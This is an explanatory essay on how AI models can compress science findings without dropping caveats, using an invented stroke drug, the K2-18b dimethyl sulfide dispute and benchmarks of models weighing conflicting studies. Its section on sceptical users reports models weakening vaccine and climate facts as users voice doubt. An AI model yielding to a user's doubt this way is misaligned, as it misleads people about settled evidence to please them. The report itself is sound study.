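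Numbers do not always help. Holst and colleagues found that 73% of the people they showed a margin of error misunderstood it. It also led some people who had read the plain-language caveat as well to think the evidence was weaker than it was. In a short summary, "a 10% chance" is probably worth including, but a margin of error probably isn't.

"Likely" expresses moderate certainty in GRADE but a probability of at least 66% in the IPCC's reports. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that even the IPCC's own authors applied its terms inconsistently. An assistant should keep the source's term where it can, and add the number when the source defines one.

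### One drug trial in 60, 25 and 12 words

Nelvorin is an invented drug, and so are its trial and all the numbers below. The full version has 60 words:

> In a trial of 2,000 adults with high blood pressure, 2% of those taking nelvorin had a stroke within two years, compared with 4% of those taking a placebo. The drug's maker funded the trial and stopped it early because the results looked good. Independent statisticians say stopping early probably exaggerated the benefit, and no other trial has tested the drug.

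The statisticians' objection is a common one. A trial that stops when its results look good is more likely to stop during a lucky run, so it tends to overestimate the benefit. The next version has 25 words:

> One trial found that nelvorin cut strokes from 4% to 2% in adults with high blood pressure, but statisticians say the result probably exaggerates the benefit because the trial was stopped early.

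This summary keeps the population, the absolute effect, the dispute and the reason for it. It omits the two-year period, the number of patients and the maker's role. It also omits the placebo, so some readers may think the same people had fewer strokes after starting the drug. Santesso and colleagues accept leaving out the comparison when it is a placebo, but not when it is another drug.

At 12 words, the numbers have to go as well:

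> Nelvorin may prevent strokes in hypertension, but statisticians doubt the benefit's size.

Readers can no longer tell whether the drug prevents 20 strokes per 1,000 people or 200. They don't know that there has been only one trial, or why the statisticians doubt it. "Hypertension" saves two words over "high blood pressure", but some people won't know what it means. For a patient, it might be better to keep the absolute effect and give up the population and the hedge:

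> Nelvorin: 20 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients, but the figure is disputed.

That is also 12 words. So is this one, which sounds more newsworthy than either:

> Nelvorin halves the risk of stroke, a trial of 2,000 adults shows.

This summary uses four words on the size of the trial, gives the effect only in relative terms, applies that effect to everyone and omits the dispute. All three summaries have the same length limit, so the limit can't be why this one is so much worse.

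### Do links make caveats unnecessary?

A summary needs caveats even if it links to the full story, because people rarely follow the link. *Pew Research Center's Google users are less likely to click on links (2025)* tracked the browsing of 900 US adults for a month. They clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

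Some of that difference may reflect the kinds of search that produce summaries, but an experiment also found a difference in the same direction. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to hide Google's AI summaries from randomly chosen users. When a summary appeared, 72% of searches ended without a click to an outside website, compared with 54% when the extension hid it. Agarwal and Sen later reported that links inside the summaries drew only about 8% of all clicks.

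People say they click more often than this. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK study in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, and 34% said so of a Google search with an AI summary. Among people who use chatbots for news, the share who say they always or often click through ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, according to Press Gazette. The Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 4%, but that figure covers all respondents in 27 markets, most of whom don't get news from chatbots.

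None of these studies looked at science summaries or phone notifications. A search without a click may also be harmless, because someone who wanted a date or a definition can stop once she has it. But a link is most useful to people who have a reason to doubt the summary, and the caveat often gives them that reason. Someone who reads only that nelvorin halves the risk of stroke has no obvious reason to look for the statisticians' objection.

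### When to exceed the limit or decline to compress

Many length limits are looser than they seem. Pew Research Center found that the typical Google summary had 67 words, enough for the 60-word account of nelvorin, although the shortest had seven. If a user asks a chatbot for one sentence, a longer sentence or a short second one is better than leaving out the caveat most likely to change her decision.

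A notification or a watch screen may cut off text beyond a fixed length, so a caveat that runs over the limit could be lost. On these displays, the assistant should put the caveat early or leave out the result and name only the subject, as in "New trial results for the stroke drug nelvorin". A voice assistant could do the same and offer to read out the details.

If a summary has no room for an explanation, it is safer to leave out a low-confidence finding. Both standard systems contain a version of this rule. GRADE lets reviewers omit the direction of an effect when the evidence is very uncertain, and the IPCC expects an explanation with any low-confidence finding.

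A notification that withholds the result can look like clickbait, and an assistant that refused to summarise any imperfect study would be useless, since nearly all studies are imperfect. The assistant should decline only when a reader might plausibly act on the summary and there is no room for the caveat that would change what they do. For example, it can report a doubtful claim about a dinosaur with "may", but should hold back a doubtful claim that patients can safely stop taking a medicine until there is room to explain it.

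## How should the pushback be represented?

When a summary has only a few words for an objection, it should use them to show how many experts share it. If nobody knows how many do, the summary should report what the objectors checked and what they found. The phrase "some scientists disagree" provides neither. Broadcasters and AI companies already have rules about giving opposing views their proper weight, but most of these rules need more room than a notification has.

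### What existing rules ask for

British broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time. The BBC's guidelines on due weight, as Verdict quotes them, said that minority views "should not necessarily be given equal weight to the prevailing consensus". On settled science, a BBC journalist could therefore mention a dissenter without presenting the issue as an even debate. Ofcom's *Broadcast Code Section 5*, the British regulator's rules on impartiality, requires broadcasters to present views "with due weight over appropriate timeframes". This lets them cover a dispute over several programmes, but a notification has to be balanced on its own.

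Encyclopedia editors often give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, and they usually leave out the views of tiny minorities. They also avoid sentences that name one person on each side, such as "Smith says the planet is warming, but Jones disputes this," which is false balance if Smith speaks for nearly the whole field.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has more detailed rules. Where there is no valid opposing view, the model should answer plainly, without false neutrality or excessive qualifications. Where there are several serious views, it should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". It should express uncertainty whenever that would, or should, affect what the user does. The *Model Spec* ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a confident wrong answer last. Deliberately withholding information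 that would materially change the user's understanding counts as a lie of omission, which is close to the deletion test for caveats.

Objections with stronger evidence are usually more widely accepted, but a strong objection can be so new that few people have heard of it. Encyclopedia editors can wait until the field has considered it, but an assistant asked about this week's paper has to write its summary before then.

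In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and wants only "yes" or "no". The approved answer is "Yes", and a reply that calls the question complex counts as a violation. One word is enough there because the answer is not in serious doubt, but the example is little help with "Does somnarel work?", where either word would mislead. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first Model Spec, from 2024, also had a default of being thorough but efficient "while respecting length limits", though that default is about length in general.

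OpenAI has since changed its rules and its models. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a question takes a disputed finding for granted, and a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary" caveats. Whether the March update improved science summaries depends on which caveats it removed.

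Anthropic has a comparable document, its constitution for Claude. Anthropic told NPR that it wants Claude to point out disputes. This is a sensible minimum, but a model could do so and still mislead, because "disputed" describes both the well-established link between HIV and AIDS and the discredited claim that LK-99 is a room-temperature superconductor.

### The parts of an objection

A summary could report who objects, why, how widely other experts share the objection, and whether anyone has answered it. In the somnarel example, a second team objects that the first analysis left out the dropouts. It is unknown how many sleep researchers agree, and the news story mentions no reply.

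When only five to ten words are left for the pushback, it is most useful to say how widely experts share the objection. Few readers can judge whether dropouts matter, but anyone can use the fact that most specialists have accepted or rejected an objection. Readers who aren't told this have to guess, and in the experiments on false balance they tended to overestimate the disagreement.

A reason for doubt given in seven words is usually too compressed for a layperson to assess, so she relies on the mere fact that somebody objected. One could reply that scientists don't settle questions by voting, and that a thoughtful reader wants the reason. A paragraph-long summary should include it.

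An assistant rarely knows how experts are divided. Researchers have surveyed experts on climate change and vaccines, but hardly ever on a claim that is a few months old. The best substitute is to report how many independent teams have checked the claim and what they found. This shows readers briefly why the claim is disputed and roughly how much support the objection has.

A word or two, such as "still disputed" or "since withdrawn", is often enough to show whether anyone has answered the objection. Who objects is usually the least important detail, since names and universities mean little to most readers, but "independent" is worth including when it is true.

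"Some scientists disagree" tells the reader only that a finding has opponents, as nearly every finding worth reporting does. "Critics say" is shorter but arguably worse, because it makes the objection sound like the opinion of professional critics, even if the people objecting have spent months reanalysing the data. "Two reanalyses found no signal" gives a number, a method and a result in five words.

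Even the third can mislead. It can make two reanalyses of the same measurements sound like two failed attempts to repeat them, but if chance skewed the original measurements, both reanalyses are affected. "Found no signal" also sounds like proof that nothing is there, when the researchers may have found only that the evidence was too weak to tell. "No convincing evidence" avoids this problem and is only one word longer than "no signal".

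The verb for the original claim matters as well. "Detected" accepts the claim, "claimed" hints that it is false, and "reported" does neither.

### Sentence forms for the four situations

Each of the four situations that people call "disputed" needs its own kind of sentence. All the examples below are under 20 words.

| Situation | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent from broad agreement | State the finding as fact, and mention the dissent only if it is the subject | "HIV causes AIDS; a handful of scientists deny it against overwhelming evidence." |
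| Live split | Say what experts agree on, then what divides them | "Physicists agree on the predictions of quantum mechanics but not on what it implies about reality." |
| Challenged new claim | Give the claim, then the result of the checks | "A team reported a room-temperature superconductor in 2023, but other laboratories could not reproduce it." |
| Apparent conflict | Give both results, each with its condition | "Oxidised LDL increased cytochrome c release in human aortic muscle cells but seemed to reduce it in monocytic cells." |

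A summary of a new HIV treatment, for example, has no reason to mention Duesberg.

The phrase "experts are divided" is easy to misuse because it sounds fair and requires no knowledge of the field. An assistant should use it only when it has evidence of a real division, such as a survey or a review that describes one, and not just because two papers reached opposite conclusions.

When describing an apparent conflict, an assistant should avoid "disagree", "contradict" and "mixed results". If nobody has found the condition that explains why the results differ, the assistant can say so: "Rat studies conflict on whether ANP stimulates or inhibits renin, for reasons that remain unclear."

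### A worked example: K2-18b

K2-18b is a planet about 120 light-years away, with roughly 2.6 times Earth's radius and 8.6 times its mass. When it passes in front of its star, gases in its atmosphere absorb some wavelengths of starlight more than others, and astronomers use the pattern to infer which gases are there. In April 2025, *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues) reported evidence of dimethyl sulfide (DMS), the related gas dimethyl disulfide (DMDS), or both, based on data from MIRI, the mid-infrared instrument on the James Webb Space Telescope. On Earth, nearly all DMS comes from living things, mostly in the oceans.

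The evidence reached a statistical strength of 3 sigma, while physicists usually want 5 sigma before they announce a discovery. *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026) also gives the result as ln B ≈ 3, where B is the probability of the data under a model with these gases divided by their probability under a model without them. B is therefore e³, or about 20. This doesn't make the odds 20 to 1 that the gases exist, because the comparison leaves out other explanations, such as a different molecule or a fault in the instrument.

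Other astronomers soon raised both possibilities. *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) combined the new data with earlier near-infrared observations. It processed the raw data in three ways, interpreted them with two programs, and found insufficient evidence for either gas. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) found that the result depended on binning, which is how astronomers group neighbouring wavelengths before analysis. The original team's grouping favoured the gases, but 87.5% of the analyses that used the critics' preferred grouping did not. The paper attributes this to red noise, which can look like a real feature because it drifts slowly instead of jumping about at random.

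Doubts continued in 2026. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) used climate and chemistry models and new laboratory measurements of the two gases, and its results support an account of the planet that doesn't need DMS. *Exploration of Exoplanet Atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026), a review, discusses the claim under the heading "Biomarker False-Positives". The review also calls a liquid ocean on K2-18b implausible without a lot of fine-tuning, but *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional* (2026) argues for one. A short summary should keep the dispute about the ocean separate from the dispute about DMS.

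In September 2026 the original team replied with a survey of ten planets. Three of the survey's four astronomers had also worked on the 2025 claim. Binet and colleagues reasoned that a pattern produced by the instrument should look similar whatever the target, and that random noise should show no significant correlation between observations. They searched for more than 150 trace gases on each planet and found hints of complex molecules on three cool planets, including K2-18b, but not on the other seven. They conclude that the features probably come from molecules rather than noise, but that identifying the molecules will take more observations. Cowing (2026) reports in *A Homogeneous Survey Of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra Of 10 Exoplanets* that the *Astrophysical Journal Letters* has accepted the paper.

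This reply addresses the noise objection, but it makes a weaker claim than the 2025 paper because it doesn't settle on DMS. It also comes from the team whose claim is in question and relies on a single MIRI observation of each planet. The telescope had observed K2-18b crossing its star six times by March 2026, according to *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026), but only one published observation used MIRI. *The Atmospheric Composition of Sub-Neptune K2-18 b and Implications for its Formation* (2025), an independent reanalysis of the near-infrared data, stresses that astronomers need to repeat such observations before relying on them. As of late 2026, nobody has confirmed DMS on K2-18b.

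A poor summary in 100 words might read:

> The James Webb Space Telescope has detected dimethyl sulfide in the atmosphere of K2-18b, a planet about 120 light-years away. On Earth, the gas comes overwhelmingly from living things, mainly in the oceans. K2-18b orbits in its star's habitable zone, where temperatures could allow liquid water, and may have an ocean beneath an atmosphere rich in hydrogen. The telescope had already found methane and carbon dioxide there. These results make K2-18b one of the most promising places to look for life outside the solar system. Critics say the signal could be noise, but the team stands by its findings.

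It does mention the objection, but only after 85 words that take the detection for granted. It attributes the objection to "critics", as if nobody had reanalysed anything, and then gives the team the last word. A better version of the same length is:

> In April 2025, astronomers using the James Webb Space Telescope reported possible signs of dimethyl sulfide on the planet K2-18b. On Earth, the gas comes mostly from living things. The evidence was modest and came mainly from one observation. Two independent reanalyses that included the same data found no statistically significant sign of the gas, and one attributed the reported signal to instrument noise. In September 2026, members of the original team replied that the signal probably comes from some molecule, but that identifying it will take more observations. Even if the molecule is dimethyl sulfide, it may not come from life.

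This version includes every part of the objection except how widely astronomers share it, which nobody has measured. To make room, it leaves out the ocean, the methane and the distance.

At 40 words, a writer who is anxious to be fair can easily produce false balance:

> Some astronomers say the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b contains dimethyl sulfide, a gas made by living things on Earth. Others disagree, and there is still strong debate over whether the planet has life.

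Nothing here tells the reader that anyone has checked the claim. The last sentence also changes the subject, since the published dispute is mainly about whether the gas is there at all. The following version is also 40 words:

> In 2025 astronomers reported possible signs that the planet K2-18b has a gas that life produces on Earth. Independent reanalyses of the data found no convincing evidence of the gas, though some of the original team think the signal is probably real.

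It leaves out the name of the gas, which most readers wouldn't recognise, and keeps the team's reply. "Real" is a little vague, because the team now argues for some molecule, not necessarily DMS, but there is no room to explain.

A poor version in 15 words:

> Webb telescope finds gas made by living things on a distant planet; some scientists disagree.

A hurried reader could take this to mean that the living things are on the planet. The objection takes three words and could refer to any part of the claim. Compare:

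> Reported hint of life-linked gas on planet K2-18b remains unconfirmed; reanalyses found no convincing evidence.

This is also 15 words. It omits the team's reply, which is a loss, but "unconfirmed" is accurate by both sides' accounts because both want more observations. Choosing "no convincing evidence" over "astronomers disagree" favours the critics. Whether a summary should favour either side is a separate question.

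Published headlines show the same range. The headline of *El James Webb halla la firma química de un océano* (Rodriguez, 2026) announces the chemical signature of an ocean without mentioning a dispute. The headline of *On Earth, dimethyl sulfide is produced overwhelmingly by life in the oceans* (Brown, 2026) takes more than 50 words to call the signature possible and the detection disputed, and to add that chemistry without life might produce the gas.

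### Hard cases

Some objectors have a stake in the outcome. This is a reason to check their objections more carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. A drug company may well find a real error in a rival's trial. The assistant should first look for the same objection from someone without a stake, and cite that person instead. If nobody else has raised it, the assistant should state the interest, as in "a reanalysis by a rival manufacturer found no difference", which adds four words. The same applies to people who defend their own findings, so the longer summaries of K2-18b make clear that the reply comes from the original team.

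Stating the interest may not be enough. In August 2017 Nigel Lawson, a former British finance minister who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group, made false claims about climate change on the BBC radio programme *Today*. Ofcom ruled that the programme had broken broadcasting rules by "not sufficiently challenging" him, according to Carbon Brief's *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. It ruled this way even though the BBC had reported criticisms of the interview on its website and examined some of his claims on the next day's programme, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

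Someone had also complained about a 2014 BBC interview in which Lawson appeared with an eminent climate scientist. The complainant thought this made their views seem equally well supported, and the BBC accepted that it should have made clear that Lawson's was a minority view. Readers of "A lobbyist disputes this" would learn about Lawson's interest but not how small a minority shares his view, which matters more.

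An objector with few publications may have a strong argument. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, found that a spreadsheet behind an influential paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff on government debt and economic growth had omitted five countries from an average. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the mistake but defended their broader conclusion. A rule that chose objectors only by prominence would have left Herndon out at first, when readers most needed to hear from him.

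An assistant can't always tell a strong argument from a confident one, but it can check whether an objection is specific enough for others to verify. Herndon, for example, pointed to particular cells in a spreadsheet, which anyone with the file could inspect. The assistant can also look for a reply from the original researchers, or for someone else who has repeated the check. If it finds neither, it can describe the objection as new and untested. If the original researchers have conceded an error, the assistant can report that, whatever the objector's reputation.

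When scientific and political disagreement mix, the summary should separate them. "Climate change remains controversial" makes a political dispute sound like a scientific one. "Human emissions are warming the planet, but politicians disagree about how fast to cut them" separates the two in 15 words. The Model Spec draws a similar line between factual questions, where the assistant should give the best-supported position, and most moral questions, where it should give relevant context without taking a stance.

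In some disputes, facts and values are harder to separate. Economists disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates, and politicians disagree about whether the higher pay is worth any such loss. Readers told only that "experts disagree about the minimum wage" can't tell which disagreement this refers to. In 20 words, an assistant can give the estimate of job losses and how far economists differ over it, and leave readers to judge whether the policy is worthwhile.

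## When should the summary say which side is better supported?

A summary should say which side is better supported when qualified people have already weighed the evidence, or when independent checks of a claim all reach the same result. It should name the source of that judgement. Without such a source, an assistant has to weigh the studies itself, and tests suggest that models do this unreliably.

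### The case for leaving judgement to the reader

On one view, an assistant should describe each side of a dispute fairly without saying which side the evidence favours. Judging that requires the assistant to weigh studies against each other, and it may do this badly. Few readers would catch the mistake, because a 20-word summary has no room for the reasoning.

A mistake is more serious when it reaches more people. A doctor who misjudges a disputed trial misleads her own patients, who may hear something different from another doctor. An assistant can give the same wrong verdict to millions of people in a day.

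A verdict can also come too early, as one based on reputation would have done when Herndon first reported the spreadsheet error.

### The case for a verdict

Someone who asks whether a supplement works usually wants to know whether to take it. "Studies disagree" doesn't help her decide, and it leaves out details the assistant may have just read, such as that the only positive study had 12 participants and the negative ones had thousands. She can't weigh that evidence from a one-sentence summary, while the assistant can, though perhaps poorly.

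An unranked summary can also make experts seem more evenly divided than they are, as the paired comments did in Koehler's experiment.

A short summary also cannot be entirely neutral, because its writer must choose which studies to mention and which verbs to use. In the K2-18b example, "no convincing evidence" already favoured the critics. If the summary states its verdict openly, the reader at least knows which side it favours.

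The second view is clearly right about lopsided disputes. How far it extends beyond them depends on how well models judge evidence.

### A benchmark that requires a choice

The most direct test is the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in November 2026. They searched a database of relations extracted from papers to find pairs, such as a drug and a disease, on which papers had reported opposite results. An AI agent sorted 88,617 questions about these pairs into four evidence states and proposed answers. Two reviewers checked 5,000 of the questions, and 3,602 passed both their review and a final automated filter.

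The table shows what each state required and how often the eight models' conclusions agreed with the reviewed answer. The models were given the state and the rule for handling it.

| Evidence state | Questions | Required answer | Agreement, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible findings | 1,440 | Combine the findings | 84–96% |
| Apparent conflict | 901 | Answer for the study condition named in the question | 72–93% |
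| Substantive conflict | 780 | Choose the better-supported conclusion and give the opposing findings as limitations | 4–34% |
| Insufficient evidence | 481 | State that the abstracts do not answer the question | 53–100% |

The models could therefore read the abstracts, and most correctly identified when the abstracts did not answer the question. Their scores fell sharply only when they had to choose between opposing findings. Having the state and the rule raised average agreement on these questions by less than one percentage point. A second LLM judge regraded a sample of the answers more leniently but found the same drop.

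The next table gives the results for substantive conflicts as percentages. The last two columns show the two most informative reasons for failure: the model made no choice, or it chose a conclusion that an abstract supported but the reviewers did not prefer.

| Model | Agreement | Failures with no choice | Failures with another supported choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 4.10 | 89 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.44 | 81 | 7 |
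| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9.62 | 74 | 12 |
| MedGemma 27B | 10.64 | 81 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.31 | 79 | 10 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 13.46 | 63 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 19.10 | 40 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.85 | 32 | 42 |

Across all eight models, 69.16% of failures came from not committing to a conclusion, and only 1.49% from misunderstanding the evidence. The two strongest models committed more often, but their judgments were not reliable. When they chose a conclusion that the abstracts supported, they agreed with the reviewers only about half the time, which is roughly what picking at random between two opposing answers would achieve. Gemini matched the reviewers on 264 questions and chose a different supported conclusion on about 216. GPT-6.1 Terra matched them on 149 and chose a different supported conclusion on about 180.

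These models might do better with more reasoning. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning switched off and Gemini with minimal reasoning, and neither is its company's most capable model.

### Does the benchmark assume its own answer?

The benchmark favours models that pick a side, because the only substantive conflicts it includes are those in which reviewers thought one conclusion was clearly better supported. Under its grading instructions, declining to choose counts as a failure "even if scientifically defensible". Models do get credit for holding back when the abstracts don't address the question, but there is no category for questions that researchers have studied well and still can't settle. The 69.16% figure therefore can't show how often holding back is a mistake in real disputes.

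The reviewers' choices are also open to question. The two reviewers agreed about 88% of the time on each check, but they were checking answers that software had proposed, so their agreement does not show that two experts would independently pick the same side.

One benchmark question was about how a gene variant called MTHFR 677TT relates to colorectal cancer. The reviewed answer was that it increases the risk. Gemini answered that it reduces the risk, citing a meta-analysis and a review among the abstracts, and was marked wrong. Medical researchers usually trust a good meta-analysis more than a single study, but the formula used to pick candidate answers for review gave original studies a slightly higher starting weight (0.65) than reviews (0.62). The reviewers still had to confirm the answer, but Gemini's reasoning looks at least as defensible as theirs.

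In other cases the models' reluctance is harder to defend. When preliminary evidence conflicted with a randomised trial, the models often mentioned the trial only as a limitation. A reader of a one-line summary would probably never learn that the stronger study had a conflicting result.

### A benchmark that requires neutrality

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts 458 questions with Google search results into five types, each with its own expected behaviour. The model should answer plainly if the sources agree, combine them if they give compatible parts of an answer, prefer newer sources to outdated ones, and disregard misinformation. If opinions or research outcomes conflict, it should describe the debate neutrally. Neutrality can therefore make an answer pass this benchmark and fail the one from Zhang and colleagues.

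One question of this last type is whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. "Studies disagree about whether fasting helps" is close to the expected answer here, but in the later benchmark an unranked answer to a substantive conflict would fail. (*ConflictScore (2026)* is a third approach, a measure of how well answers handle contradictions among their sources.)

It seems much easier to get a model to describe a debate neutrally than to judge it well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model in the 2025 study, behaved as expected on only 36.2% of the conflicting questions with a standard prompt. It tended to give one viewpoint, or to give several and strongly favour one. When the researchers told it the type of conflict, the figure rose to 87.9%. In the later benchmark, telling models about a substantive conflict hardly improved their choices.

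Neutrality is not always the better goal. Cattan and colleagues put "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" in the same category as "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" Trials can answer the paracetamol question, at least for a particular kind of pain, but no experiment will settle the question about human nature. When trials can answer a question, a neutral summary is appropriate only if they leave the answer open.

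### How well do models weigh evidence?

Other tests have found that a model's verdict can depend on things unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six small open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. Reversing the order of the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. On average, the models were right 82.5% of the time when the correct page came first and 71.4% when it came second. With no pages, they were right 82.4% of the time, so the conflicting pages lowered average accuracy only when the correct one came second.

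Models may also give too much weight to a source's date. In tests with invented data, *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models responded more consistently to how recent evidence was than to explicit information about its reliability. An objection is almost always newer than the claim it challenges, so a model with this habit could favour critics regardless of the strength of their case.

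Models can also lean towards the result they expect. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) describes a test that used invented records from 12 laboratories, some of which had accidentally swapped every increase and decrease. Models had to work out which laboratories had made the mistake. One answer fitted 23 of the 24 clues. Another fitted 22 but made the results look more like textbook biology.

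When the clues were bare logical statements, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best-fitting answer in 90% of the 48 cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When the same clues appeared as scientific reports, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 65% and Claude's to 27%, with Claude usually choosing the rival. After some pairs of results were reversed so that biology no longer favoured the rival, while the logic stayed the same, Claude's score rose to 79%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose to 77%, which could be due to chance.

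Claude could clearly do the logic, so its difficulty was in deciding what the reports implied and which ones to compare. It scored 44% when the researchers asked it to restate the problem formally, and 92% when they also mentioned that two laboratories had run each experiment. A surprising result often does deserve extra doubt, and Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that the answer supported by more clues is always the more scientific one. But if someone asks whether a new study has overturned an old belief, a verdict that mostly repeats the old belief is little use to her, and she can't tell where the verdict came from.

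Models have also often failed to reproduce the conclusions of experts who read the same studies. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested 24 models on 284 questions from Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical evidence. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched 62% of the conclusions, and all 24 gave too much weight to low-quality findings.

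Newer systems are better but still far from perfect. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) scored agents on how completely and accurately they reproduced published conclusions, where 1 is a perfect score. Their scores fell by 0.02 to 0.17 when they couldn't see the published review. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the latest models tested, scored 0.411 without it.

### Can a model count opinions instead?

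An assistant might avoid weighing the evidence by reporting what most researchers think, but working that out from their papers is also difficult.

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools the 102 articles from a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Only 18 of the articles discussed the plume in any depth, and the other 84 mentioned it only in passing. The tools recognised all 18, but they also classed 40% to 79% of the other 84 as substantial discussions. An assistant that counted papers this way would greatly exaggerate how many researchers had examined the question.

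The tools then wrote syntheses, under instructions not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one. The synthesis from Google's NotebookLM still included the phrase "absolute consensus". One of the two experts who graded the syntheses noticed that all three tools sounded unusually confident when describing where the literature agreed. One synthesis also described the plume as moist, although the scientists who first described it meant warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the articles make the same error, so counting papers would have seemed to confirm it.

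*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to measure support for nine proposed explanations of high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at temperatures the standard theory cannot explain. The model read the abstracts of nearly 18,000 highly cited papers and scored how strongly each paper supported each explanation. About 5,400 of the papers supported at least one explanation. On a sample of 50 papers, rewording the prompt hardly changed the scores, but switching models changed them more.

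The resulting map matched much of what physicists already knew about their field, including its divisions. But when Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to highly cited papers and newer methods, support shifted between explanations, so the apparent consensus depended partly on the weighting. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish citations that endorse a paper from those that criticise it, and can't settle which of several contradictory theories is correct. A model could use such a map to justify the sentence "Physicists still favour several explanations", but not to say which one is right.

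### When the user doubts the answer

A verdict is of little use if an assistant drops it as soon as the user sounds sceptical. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) looked for this in three small, older open models, using 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution. Some prompts were neutral, and others expressed concern or doubt.

None of the models shifted to false balance after a single doubtful question. On climate change, Llama 3.1 used nearly three times as many phrases asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen 2.5 showed a smaller increase and a softer tone. Mistral hardly changed, but this may be accidental, because tests of its internal activity suggested that it barely detected the user's doubt.

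The exceptions are more worrying. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. Over five turns of increasing doubt about climate change, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated the basic facts less firmly. Qwen's answers weakened the most overall. Cheon relied largely on counting particular phrases, and current assistants may behave differently. Even so, a developer who checks only one reply to one sceptical question could miss the problem.

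### When is a verdict warranted?

An assistant's safest verdict is one that qualified people have already reached, for example in a systematic review, an official assessment or a survey of experts. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) tested four open-weight AI agents on 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The agents' answers failed 29.8% of the time when they never found the review and 2.3% of the time when they found and read it, with all of the latter failures due to citation penalties.

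The comparison is partly circular, since the benchmark grades agreement with the review, and reading the review reveals the expected answer. The grading also relies on an LLM judge and on criteria that doctors have not yet checked. But an assistant in everyday use is free to consult reviews, and if a good one exists, finding it will probably help the reader more than weighing the evidence from scratch, however skilfully.

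The summary should rely only on a review that is current and covers the question. In one case, an agent relied on a 2020 Cochrane review even though the review's database entry mentioned newer ones. The agent reported low certainty, but the current review found high-certainty evidence that the treatment made no difference. A review of a drug's effects in adults also can't answer a question about its effects in children.

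If there is no review, an assistant can still reasonably say which side is better supported when several independent checks agree, as they did for LK-99, or when the original researchers withdraw the claim. Reanalyses that share a dataset are not fully independent, and five news stories about one reanalysis count as one check.

Sometimes an assistant can say which method is better without saying whether the finding is true. Nobody has reviewed the somnarel evidence, but a summary can use statisticians' general preference for counting dropouts:

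> In over-60s, somnarel's sleep benefit disappeared when a second team counted dropouts, as statisticians generally recommend.

This 16-word summary shows which analysis to trust more, unlike the earlier somnarel summaries, but it leaves out the size of the effect and that the insomnia was mild.

If none of these conditions holds, the summary should describe the question as unresolved. This is more informative than "studies disagree", because it means nobody has found a good reason to prefer one side. An assistant should also have stronger grounds before favouring one side when a mistake would do serious harm.

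### Naming the source in a few words

A summary that says which side is better supported should name the source of that judgement. The examples below use invented findings from later research on nelvorin, the fictional stroke drug.

| Basis for the verdict | Example | Words spent on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | "A 2026 Cochrane review found that nelvorin probably reduces strokes." | 6 |
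| Official assessment | "European regulators concluded that nelvorin's benefits outweigh its risks." | 4 |
| Independent checks | "Four independent trials found no benefit from nelvorin." | 4 |
| The assistant's own reading | "In the two largest trials, nelvorin did not prevent strokes." | 5 |

"The evidence suggests" is short, but it sounds like the view of the whole field even when it is one model's impression of three abstracts. When an assistant has to rely on its own reading, it should say why it favours one side, so that the reader can disagree. If it cites a review, it should include the year, because reviews go out of date.

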